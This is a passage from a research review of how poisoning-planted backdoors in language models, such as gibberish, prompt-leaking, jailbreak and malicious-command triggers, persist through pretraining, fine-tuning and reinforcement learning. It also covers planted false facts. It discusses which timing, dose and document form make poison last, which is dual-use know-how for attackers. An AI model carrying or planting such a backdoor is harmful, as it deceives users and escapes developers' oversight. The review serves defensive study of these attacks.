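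Three cases are too few to show which way of mixing makes a backdoor last, and the researchers decline to draw a rule from them. The cases do show that a near-perfect ASR doesn't reliably predict durability. ASR can't rise above 100%, so it can't measure further strengthening beyond that point, and models with the same score can differ in how durable their backdoors are. An attacker can also benefit from poisoning early, because near-trigger accuracy recovers during clean training, as described above, which leaves a more precise backdoor that is harder to detect.

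Even 3,000 steps are only about 2% of Pythia's run, or 6 billion of its 300 billion tokens. These tests show that a backdoor weakens but survives a short stretch of clean pretraining, not whether it would survive the other half of the run.

The from-scratch runs don't show this either, even though they cover all of pretraining. With 250 poisoned documents scattered at random, the average gap between one and the next is 0.4% of the run, and the average gap between the last one and the end of training is about the same, so the researchers were always testing a model that had recently trained on poisoned documents.

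These runs do offer indirect evidence about shorter gaps. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model trained on about 48 million. If a model lost most of what it learned from a document within a billion tokens, the larger model should have needed many more poisoned documents than the smaller one, but it didn't. Either a document's effect lasts for about a billion tokens, or larger models learn enough extra from each document to make up for what they lose.

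### Early, late or spread out in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them with the poison in different places. Souly and colleagues tested their jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by putting the poisoned examples and the matching refusals all at the beginning of the dataset, all at the end, or spread evenly through it. The datasets had 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and the learning rate stayed constant throughout.

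Spreading the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. Putting them all at the end worked about as well when there were 100 or more, but 20 at the end had little effect. According to the paper's text, 20 at the beginning were enough. If forgetting were the only factor, 20 examples should have worked better at the end than at the beginning, because a backdoor planted at the end has no clean training after it.

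The two placements differ only in whether the harmless fine-tuning comes before or after the poison, so the researchers conclude that harmless fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn but doesn't completely remove one the model has already learned. Their other results fit this, since late poisoning needed fewer examples when less harmless training came before it. They have no good explanation, but suggest that harmless training may move the parameters to a point from which the model learns the poisoned behaviour less readily. This effect of harmless training didn't appear in Pythia, but the researchers used thousands of poisoned passages there, and in Llama the effect disappears at around 100.

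The evidence for this reversal is shaky. According to the paper's text, 20 poisoned examples work at the beginning of training, but the caption for the same results describes poison placed there as mostly ineffective for both dataset sizes. The two descriptions may differ because 20 early examples leave a partial backdoor, which could be called either a success or a failure. This contradiction doesn't affect the finding that 20 examples fail at the end, but the claim that the same 20 work at the beginning needs confirmation.

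Spreading out the poison may work better for reasons that have little to do with timing. Llama was trained in batches of 32, so 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fill little more than one batch when placed together. Spread across 10,000 examples, the 20 poisoned ones would land in almost 20 of the 313 batches. The Pythia experiments showed that poison is less effective when it is packed densely into batches. This doesn't affect the comparison between poisoning at the beginning and at the end, since both concentrate the poison equally.

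The researchers also poisoned the model at the beginning and then kept fine-tuning it on harmless examples for much longer. After 100,000 of them, the ASR had fallen almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. (The paper gives this as 32,000 steps, but at its stated batch size it would be about 3,100.)

Harmless data barely weakened the backdoor when the researchers mixed the poisoned examples at random into a dataset of 100,000, but a similar amount nearly erased the backdoor when it came after the poisoned examples. So the dataset-size finding, that clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, holds only while poisoned examples keep appearing in training. Their number predicts the backdoor's success much less well when a long stretch of clean data follows them.

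### The learning rate at the end of a run

All of these tests used a constant learning rate, which real training runs seldom do. When Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a rate that fell steadily to zero, spreading the poison out worked as well as before, but putting it at the end failed, even with numbers of examples that had worked at a constant rate. They attributed this to the small learning rate at the end of the run.

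In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals placed at the end make up the last 2% of training. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value over that stretch, compared with 50% for examples spread through the whole run. Forgetting is not a problem for examples that appear this late, but they hardly change the model.

A document near the end thus has less effect because the learning rate has fallen, and the effect of one near the beginning is weakened by all the training that follows. The best place may be somewhere in between. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find it. The researchers measured finished models' loss on each batch of their training data and plotted it against when the batch had appeared. The lowest point of this curve marks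 the batches that the model retains best. Placing high-quality data there gave a lower final loss on held-out text than the usual practice of placing it at the end.

They also found that developers can largely predict the curve from the settings of the optimiser. Most language-model developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which does two things at every step. It moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, and it shrinks each parameter by a small fraction λη, where λ is a setting called weight decay. The movement made at step i therefore shrinks a little at every later step. What is left of it at the last step, T, is proportional to

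w(i) = η(i) × (1 − λη(i+1)) × (1 − λη(i+2)) × … × (1 − λη(T))

The first factor gives more weight to steps with a high learning rate, and the remaining factors give more weight to steps near the end. The table shows the combined effect for an illustrative run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. It compares a learning rate that falls linearly throughout with one that stays constant until the last fifth of the run, then falls. Each figure is the share of a full-sized update that remains at the end.

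| Point in the run | Rate falls throughout | Rate falls in last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 4.5% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 70% | 19% | 14% |
| 85% | 13% | 43% |
| 95% | 4.9% | 23% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The best point comes later in training when the learning rate stays high for longer. If the rate falls steadily, the best point is about 68% of the way through the run. If the rate falls only late in the run, it is at about 86%, shortly after the drop begins.

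These figures are not a forecast for any real backdoor. The formula implies that almost nothing from the first quarter of training survives, yet finished models still know the grammar they learned then, because later text keeps reinforcing it. A backdoor gets no such reinforcement once the poisoned documents stop, so the formula may fit backdoors better than it fits grammar. It also leaves out any way in which later training actively undoes or preserves earlier learning. The researchers' full account adds a term for how far the run has progressed, because the parameter values that suit a given batch drift as the model trains.

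The formula can't explain why Llama lost its backdoor. Over 3,100 steps at the learning rate that Souly and colleagues used, even a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink an update by less than 2%, yet the ASR fell almost to zero. The harmless examples must have moved the parameters in ways that disturbed the backdoor, although none of them dealt with harmful requests.

The schedule in which the learning rate falls late has become common in pretraining under the name warmup-stable-decay. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that the final stage, or cooldown, typically takes up about 20% of training, and shows that the model's perplexity on held-out text drops sharply during it. The cooldown overlaps with what developers call midtraining. Two experiments could both insert documents in the cooldown and get opposite results, because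 a document at its start produces a nearly full-sized update and is followed by at most a fifth of the run, while a document at its end barely affects the model.

### Facts and passages inserted at known points

Memorisation researchers have run the experiment that is missing for backdoors. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of open models on ordinary web text with extra material inserted, such as book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They repeated each item up to 256 times and left some out for comparison. They also removed matching documents from the web text, so they knew exactly how often each item appeared in training.

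In six of these models, each with a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, the insertions appeared in only one half or one quarter of the run. When the material appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained it. Copies saved during training show that a model can learn such material and then forget it when it stops appearing. When the material appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised more of it than a model trained on the same material throughout the run.

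After the first quarter, the model trained on 75 billion tokens of clean data, about twelve times as many as in the longest clean stretch on which Souly and colleagues tested their backdoor. None of this data contradicted the inserted passages, so continued training alone made the model forget them. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early so that the model forgets it.

The strong result for the last quarter and the failure of late poison in Llama under a falling learning rate probably differ because "late" means different things in the two cases. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, it averages 12.5% of its starting value over the last quarter of a run, but only 1% over the last fiftieth, where the 100 poisoned examples sat in the larger Llama dataset.

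*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) measured how quickly a model forgets new facts. The researchers inserted facts into the training of OLMo-1B, an open model, starting from copies already trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They then tracked how much of the model's improvement on those facts remained as training continued. The remaining improvement fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of further training, the same shape that Souly and colleagues found for their backdoor.

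The slope was somewhat gentler for facts inserted later. After training on several wordings of a fact, the middle copy of the model lost about 26% of its gain in exact recall for every tenfold increase in further training, and the late copy lost about 22% (assuming the logarithms are base 10). For questions that required combining facts, the losses were 19% and 15%. Results from the earliest copy were too unstable to fit a line to, so the evidence is weakest for the start of training, as it is in the poisoning experiments.

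If extended, the fitted lines for exact recall would reach zero after 13 to 60 billion tokens, depending on the condition. This may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. The effects of successive documents can add up as long as each one arrives well before the effect of the last has gone, so the exact amount of clean text between them matters less. In the from-scratch runs with 250 documents, the average gap between poisoned documents was at most about a billion tokens.

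If backdoors faded like OLMo's facts, 250 scattered documents might also stop being enough as the corpus grows from about 3 trillion tokens to 15 trillion, a size developers now use. Over that range, the average gap between the documents grows from 13 billion tokens to 60 billion. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a fading rate from isolated facts in a model with a billion parameters to a repeated pattern in much larger models.

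Wei and colleagues found some evidence that longer gaps matter. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same inserted material, spread over either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of repetitions, the model trained on more clean text memorised less on nearly all tests. Souly and colleagues did not see this dilution when they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size.

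The two results may be compatible. Wei and colleagues measured how well a model retained each of many separate passages, using scores that can show small changes. Souly and colleagues measured one simple pattern shared by all their documents, and a modest weakening would not show once the backdoor worked nearly every time. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions, which fits the idea that model size hides some of the effect of dilution in Souly and colleagues' main comparison.

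### Forgetting and replacement

Documents at the end of training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) reports a small experiment in which every model starts from the same parameters and trains on the same 153,600 samples in 600 steps, with only the order changed. The samples include about 55,500 extra repetitions of some target patterns, which are placed early, spread evenly or placed late. Another setting controls how much the model forgets at each step.

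With that setting at zero, order made almost no difference. The model gave the target patterns a probability only 0.02 higher when the repetitions came late than when they came early. With steady forgetting, the probability was 0.42 for early repetitions, 0.64 for evenly spaced ones and 0.72 for late ones. The probability of the other patterns fell from 0.51 with early repetitions to 0.44 with even spacing and 0.14 with late ones. Even spacing therefore kept most of the gain for the target patterns and reduced the probability of the others much less than late placement did.

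The repetitions made up more than a third of these samples, thousands of times the largest share in the from-scratch poisoning runs. A few hundred documents at the end of pretraining would therefore not displace anything on this scale. The experiment is more useful for showing that the order of the data barely matters when the model doesn't forget, and matters more the more it forgets. Timing results from one training setup may therefore not apply to another in which the model forgets at a different rate.

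In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) examined the same contrast in full-sized models. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text in date order, from 2018 to 2025, and compared it with a model trained on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024. They tested both on over 7,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached a given team in a given year.

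Each yearly copy of the date-ordered model did best on facts from the year just before its data ended, and in later copies, performance on older facts fell relative to newer ones. But when the models had to write out their answers, later copies still did well on older years compared with earlier copies, because they had trained on much more text overall. The shuffled model did worst on recent facts and scored close to chance for 2024, although its training data included pages from that year. The researchers think this is because web crawls keep collecting the same older pages, so older facts appear more often in the training data.

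This apparent advantage for late documents rests on a comparison with two weaknesses. The models trained on pages from different ranges of years, as the researchers acknowledge. Each yearly copy also went through its own 30,000-step cooldown before testing, normally on pages from the latest year, while the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The newest facts therefore came last in training and also coincided with the falling learning rate, and the main results can't separate these effects.

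The choice of data for the cooldown has a measurable effect. When Fabre and colleagues ended the 2021 copy's training with pages from 2024 instead of 2021, its score on general language tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. They attribute this to the better quality of the 2024 pages. A good result for late documents can therefore come from their quality, the learning rate or the lack of later training, and an experiment has to vary these one at a time to separate their effects.

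### Would a backdoor planted early last?

The memorisation experiments suggest that a backdoor would fade once the poisoned documents stopped appearing, at least if models forget backdoors the way they forget passages or facts. In both cases, the model no longer sees the original material and gradually forgets it while training on unrelated data. Two other results support this: the two decay curves have similar shapes, and the Llama backdoor almost disappeared after long fine-tuning on harmless examples.

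There are reasons to expect a backdoor to last longer than a memorised passage, though. The model only has to recognise the trigger and then write almost any nonsense, whereas reciting a passage requires it to get a long series of particular words right. The poisoned documents also show the model the same pattern in different contexts, while copies of a book passage only repeat the same words. Souly and colleagues' largest models kept building up the behaviour across gaps averaging a billion tokens, which suggests that the pattern is fairly durable. None of this is direct evidence about gaps of 100 billion tokens or more.

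A model may also keep traces of its training after it loses the behaviour that training taught. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets one after another and then examined its activations, the internal values it computes as it reads. It found a direction in these activations along which the datasets lined up in training order, with the most recent at one end and material the model had never seen at the other. The order was still detectable after further training on all the datasets mixed together, although nothing in that training favours keeping it. Nobody has shown that such traces make a faded backdoor easier to bring back, but a low ASR after clean training doesn't prove that the model has returned to the state it would have been in without the poison.

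The most recent work on pretraining poison doesn't settle the matter. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) put all its documents at random positions and lists as unknown whether poison would persist differently in midtraining. There is reason to expect that it would, because little pretraining follows midtraining and the learning rate is still fairly high in its early part. But the learning rate is close to zero in the later part, and the higher-quality text around the poison might interfere with it more, or less, than ordinary web pages do.

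A direct test would confine the same several hundred backdoor documents to a different tenth of pretraining in each run and keep everything else unchanged. Researchers would need to test the model both just after the last poisoned document and at the end of the run, to distinguish a backdoor the model never learned from one it forgot. They would also need to repeat the runs under a second learning-rate schedule, because the best insertion point probably depends on the schedule. The six timing runs in *Hubble* show that such an experiment is feasible with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

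## Does the implanted behaviour survive post-training?

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the behaviours they planted during pretraining were still measurable after SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues found that brief corrective fine-tuning removed nearly all of a backdoor, though they did not post-train the gibberish models behind their 250-document figure. Both results can be right because the two groups used very different post-training. Training aimed at a planted behaviour removes it quickly, while training on other things sometimes leaves it in place and sometimes gradually weakens it.

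### Three backdoors through SFT and DPO

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published what they describe as the first test of whether poison from pretraining lasts through post-training. They trained each OLMo model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset. For each planted behaviour, they trained a separate set of models in five sizes, with poisoned documents placed at random positions and making up 0.1% of the tokens. The documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Because an outsider would not know which chat format the developer planned to use, the researchers wrote the documents in other formats. The behaviour therefore had to carry over to a format it had never appeared in.

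The researchers began post-training with SFT on two public datasets, one of helpful conversations and the other, HH-RLHF, of answer pairs that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For safety training, they used the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, except those that a safety classifier judged unsafe. They then applied DPO to the same datasets.

The gibberish backdoor survived both stages almost intact. Poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers when the prompt contained the trigger, and the perplexity of their answers matched that of unpoisoned models when it didn't.

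A second backdoor made the model repeat its whole prompt, which could expose confidential instructions or private information. The researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the right order in the answer, and compared this with unpoisoned models given a hand-written request to reveal the prompt. The backdoor extracted slightly less than the hand-written request in the 604-million-parameter model, but more in models with over a billion parameters. The backdoor's advantage grew when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one that leaked the most.

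After post-training, the jailbreak backdoor no longer made the model comply with harmful requests. However, the model's answers to prompts containing the trigger often broke down into incoherent text, which did not happen in the unpoisoned model. The poisoned model had therefore retained something it learned about the trigger.

A few samples from the 7-billion-parameter models before post-training suggest that the jailbreak was weak from the start. The model with the prompt-repeating backdoor reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly. The jailbreak model answered a harmful request with a rambling paragraph, useless as instructions. This supports the researchers' suspicion that the jailbreak was too complex for models with so little training, though one sample can't establish how well a model learned a behaviour.

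Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, provide the base-model scores missing here for two of the three backdoors. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the newer OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens, with ten unrelated experiments sharing the training run. Prompt-repeating documents made up 0.1% of the data and gibberish documents 0.01%, each type with its own trigger. Both backdoors worked in the finished base model, and without the triggers it behaved much like an unpoisoned model.

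Bordt and Pawelczyk tested a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, about ten times as many as Zhang and colleagues' largest model. The two backdoors therefore don't depend on the original experiment's short training. But Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model before any safety training, so they confirmed only that pretraining can plant these behaviours.

### A million tokens and 250 documents

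Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate tenfold at a time to find the smallest amount of poison that would persist through SFT and DPO. They did this only for gibberish, their most effective attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, but they do not claim one at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% is about a million tokens. That is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues' threshold lies between 100,000 tokens, which failed, and a million. Souly and colleagues' lies between 168,000 tokens (100 documents), which also failed, and 420,000. These similar thresholds do not establish that post-training barely weakens a gibberish backdoor, or that one implanted with 250 documents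 would survive it.

The first figure, though, describes models after post-training, while the second describes base models. The documents also differ in length. The gibberish reply in Zhang and colleagues' documents was a random string of 256 bytes, and a token normally covers at least one byte. Even with the rest of the chat, each document is unlikely to run much beyond 300 tokens, so a million tokens would be at least 3,000 documents. If the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens, the smallest amount known to persist is more than ten times the 250-document figure.

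The form of the documents could also matter. Zhang and colleagues planted gibberish as an assistant's reply in a chat, which is close to how a post-trained model writes, whereas Souly and colleagues placed it after a passage of ordinary text. A model that had learned to switch to gibberish partway through a web page might not do so when answering a user, even if post-training left the backdoor intact.

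No published work seems to test the 250-document gibberish models after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from the five 250-document runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which all scored 0.0% already at the end of SFT. Those runs used much shorter documents and a harder behaviour, so they don't show whether the gibberish behaviour would survive.

### Training against the planted behaviour

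Souly and colleagues tested what they call simulated alignment on models with the language-switch backdoor. They treated writing in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. Real safety training teaches a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests, so they prepared 2,000 examples of answering German prompts in English.

The poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had never been trained to follow instructions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned some copies on up to 52,000 general instruction examples, then trained them on the corrective examples for 250 steps, with eight examples per step. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the instruction training.

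They also corrected two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had poisoned during fine-tuning with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples, roughly as many as it took to plant the backdoor, greatly weakened it. With 100 or more, the ASR stayed below 30%, but it did not reach zero in tests of up to 1,000 examples.

The researchers describe the corrective examples as German questions with English answers and no trigger. The training therefore discouraged the model from writing in German, but did not include the English prompts containing the trigger that activated the backdoor. The correction still carried over to those prompts, perhaps because the model learned a general rule against writing in German.

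An appendix to the paper describes the pretraining attacks as not persisting through post-training, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which behaviour to correct, and real post-training covers thousands of subjects instead of one. The simulation is more realistic for a behaviour that developers already train against, such as helping with a crime.

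### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024), which used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models. One backdoor made the model insert security flaws into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective removal method, and it worked better on smaller models.

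*Sleeper Agents* shows that a strong backdoor can withstand safety training, whereas the jailbreak backdoor failed, a contrast Zhang and colleagues point out. The strength of the initial backdoors may explain the difference. Hubinger and colleagues firmly established theirs with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, while Zhang and colleagues scattered poison through pretraining, which may have produced only a weak one. *Sleeper Agents* does not show whether scattered web documents can create a backdoor as strong as the one it tested.

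*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks a backdoor in coding assistants through both SFT and reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (a different group from Zhang and colleagues) fine-tuned three open coding models to issue a malicious command when a trigger appeared in the code or task description. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 SFT updates on records of successfully completed programming tasks and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither the later training nor the tests included any of the tasks used to plant the backdoor.

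| Model | ASR before SFT | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the backdoor, even though the clean data did not address it. More SFT on the same data weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is a difference of one case.

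In a second test, the trigger appeared at the first suitable place in the task, and the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The rise amounts to six cases in one of three models, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would recur. They note that Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight rise in one configuration and considered noise and improved ability as possible explanations.

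The reinforcement learning may have been too weak to be a good test of whether the backdoor survives it. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 6.7% of benchmark tasks to 9.0%, while the smallest model stayed at 6.7% and the largest fell from 5.3% to 4.7%. If training hardly changed what the models could do, there was little reason to expect it to change the backdoor. However, Zhan and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where reinforcement learning improved performance on ordinary tasks but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

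### Pretraining poison and reinforcement learning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* poisons the pretraining data, then applies all three stages of post-training (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning) using only clean data. The SFT data was about half terminal commands and other coding help and half general conversation and reasoning, plus about 15,000 safety examples. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each of 200 terminal tasks, and training favoured attempts that scored above the average of the others.

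The success rates given earlier for this backdoor were measured with 32 attempts allowed per prompt. The table gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded, averaged over three training runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Trigger | Model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Stronger | 1.7 billion | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
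| Stronger | 4 billion | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Weaker | 0.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Weaker | 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Weaker | 4 billion | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

With the stronger trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command in about half of its attempts after every stage. DPO made no visible difference to any model. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate somewhat in most of them but did not change the strongest backdoor. Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, so post-training can't have introduced it.

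Unlike in the coding experiment, the reinforcement learning here clearly worked, since it greatly improved the models' accuracy on ordinary terminal commands. The backdoor therefore survived training that changed the models' behaviour in the same general area.

The later stages, however, may have had little effect because they involved so little training. Going by the stated settings, SFT ran for about 11,000 steps, DPO for about 220 and reinforcement learning for about 60. DPO's peak learning rate was also forty times lower than SFT's. None of these experiments included large-scale reinforcement learning of the kind Zhan and colleagues describe for Composer 2, Cursor's commercial coding model.

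It is also unclear how much SFT weakened the backdoor. Scores from before SFT are little help, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format. Before SFT, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the stronger trigger produced the command at least once on 85% of prompts, while another did so on 1.3%. A rate of about 50% per attempt after SFT could therefore reflect nearly all of the backdoor's original strength or only part of it.

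### Does post-training remove only what it trains against?

The three backdoors that Zhang and colleagues planted are the easiest to compare directly, because their models had the same sizes, poisoning rate and post-training. The backdoors that made models produce gibberish or repeat their prompts survived post-training, but the jailbreak, which the safety training countered most directly, did not. The harmful requests in the jailbreak's poisoned documents came from HH-RLHF, the dataset also used for the safety training. This suggests that planted behaviours survive when post-training does not address them.

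This explanation doesn't easily account for why 2,000 English answers removed the German backdoor, while SFT and DPO on ordinary conversations left the gibberish backdoor working. Every SFT example is a coherent answer, so in a sense ordinary post-training also constantly trains against gibberish.

A possible answer lies in how SFT changes a model. The model assigns each possible next token a score z, then converts the scores into probabilities. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token. For any wrong token k, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is

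∂L/∂z_k = p_k

where p_k is the probability the model currently gives that token. A gradient step therefore pushes down the score of a wrong token in proportion to how likely the model was to produce it.

A language model will usually answer a German question in German. If it gives a German word a probability of 0.9 where the corrective example has an English one, training pushes against the German word with a strength of 0.9. Now suppose a model with a gibberish backdoor is trained on an ordinary question without the trigger, and it gives some random symbol a probability of one in a million. The push against that symbol is only 0.000001. The model already answers the question sensibly, so the example corrects almost nothing.

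The same reasoning applies to the jailbreak. A base model complies with harmful requests even without a trigger, so safety training has plenty of this behaviour to correct. The reasoning also applies to reinforcement learning, where the model learns only from its own attempts. If the trigger is absent and the planted command never appears in those attempts, the reward can't penalise it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the post-trained models never produced the command without the trigger on a standard set of terminal tasks.

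*Sleeper Agents* may be another such case. Zhang and colleagues describe its safety training as using clean data, and training on clean data has little to correct in a model that behaves well without its trigger. But this explanation is inferred from how the loss works, and none of these experiments tested it directly.

The account also can't explain why backdoors sometimes fade when post-training is unrelated to them. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, SFT reduced the ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%, although the models didn't issue the malicious command in any of the 100 test cases without the trigger. As the previous section described, Llama lost its jailbreak backdoor almost completely after training on 100,000 harmless examples. Such training changes parameters that the planted behaviour depends on, even though it doesn't target the behaviour directly.

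This indirect erosion seems to be slower than targeted correction. It took thousands of updates in the coding models and in Llama, while 50 to 100 corrective examples were enough to weaken the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison is rough because the models and learning rates differed. Still, even when post-training doesn't target a backdoor, a long enough run of unrelated training can have much of the same effect as a short targeted one.

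### Model size, method and amount of poison

Model size can't account for the conflict between Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues. Gibberish persisted in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the German backdoor disappeared from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion. Size may still affect how strongly a backdoor persists. Hubinger and colleagues found more persistence in larger models, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found higher success rates. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for prompt-repeating, and in the coding experiment the 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor than the one with 7 billion. (The larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is not a simple test of size.)

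The training method doesn't explain the conflict either. Both groups used SFT, and the DPO that Zhang and colleagues added should have made the behaviour less likely to persist. Across these experiments, SFT accounts for nearly all of the removal that researchers measured stage by stage. But the DPO and reinforcement-learning stages were so short that this doesn't show SFT works better for the same amount of training.

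The amount of poison matters, but it doesn't explain why one backdoor lasted and the other didn't, either. Planting the German behaviour in Pythia took roughly 4,000 passages with 300 tokens of German each, or about 1.2 million tokens. That is slightly more than the million tokens used to plant the gibberish behaviour, which persisted through SFT and DPO. For more complex behaviours, the amount seems to determine whether there is anything to remove. In the 4-billion-parameter runs with less poison, described earlier, the planted command was already rare by the end of SFT.

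How the poison reached the model is harder to rule out as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues spread theirs throughout pretraining, whereas Pythia was poisoned in a short burst late in training. A pattern repeated while a model is still learning the language may become more deeply embedded than one learned in a few steps. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of GPT-3.5-turbo's parameters, which could make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

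Whether the behaviour survives also seems to depend on the kind of document used to plant it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared example conversations that displayed the behaviour with ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact. After all of post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model with the stronger trigger produced the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts if it had been trained on the prose, and on 3.2% if it had been trained on the conversations. The researchers suggest that SFT, which also consists of conversations, overwrites a way of responding but doesn't contradict a stated fact. They couldn't properly score the base models, so it is also possible that the conversations taught the model less to begin with.

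A backdoor has some protection from post-training because the developer's data almost never contain its trigger. Good conduct learned from alignment data would not have this protection, because it has to appear on ordinary prompts, which SFT and reinforcement learning train on directly. Post-training could strengthen that conduct where the examples agree with it. Where they don't, the conduct could disappear as quickly as the German answers did.

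## Do behaviours without a trigger take hold as cheaply?

Small amounts of data can produce untriggered behaviours, but nobody has shown that a near-constant number of documents is enough. In pretraining, about a million poisoned tokens have had a small but measurable effect. In fine-tuning, a few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice have changed a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the examples.

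The comparison with alignment data depends on behaviours without a trigger, because a value or habit has to show on ordinary inputs, where other documents also affect how the model responds. The ideal learner described earlier would need planted documents in proportion to the number of clean documents that give the opposite answer. That number may be small even in a huge corpus, because only documents relevant to the question count.

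### Planted preferences and false facts

Zhang and colleagues tested behaviour without a trigger using 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. They picked the favoured product in each pair at random, and for the facts they always favoured the wrong answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. They used GPT-4o to write 50 questions about each pair, put 40 into the poisoned documents and kept 10 for testing. Each poisoned document was a chat in which a user asked for a comparison and the assistant gave the favoured answer.

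The researchers tested each model on held-out questions with two prepared answers, one for each side, and checked which answer the model assigned a higher probability. They compared how often the poisoned and unpoisoned models favoured the planted side. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models still consistently favoured the planted answers, for both products and facts. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both states.

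This score records which answer is more likely, but not by how much. Changing the preference of a model that was almost undecided between two printer brands counts as much as reversing a well-established fact. The test questions also covered the same 100 pairs as the poisoned chats. The results show that the planted answers carried over to new wordings, but not whether the model became less truthful about anything else.

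The researchers ran this test only at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens, and looked for the smallest effective amount of poison only with the gibberish backdoor. If the 100 pairs shared the poison equally, each received about a million tokens, roughly the smallest amount that made gibberish persist. But the chats were short, and if each was 50 tokens long, a million tokens would make 20,000 chats per pair, with each of the 40 questions appearing about 500 times. The experiment shows that pretraining can plant a belief that needs no trigger and lasts through post-training, but it doesn't show how little poison that takes.

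The clean text may also have counteracted the planted answers less than it seems. The web contains plenty of text about the height of Everest, but probably few chats in which someone asks which of two mountains is taller and gets a one-sentence answer. Many product comparisons have no agreed answer that a model could learn from the clean text.

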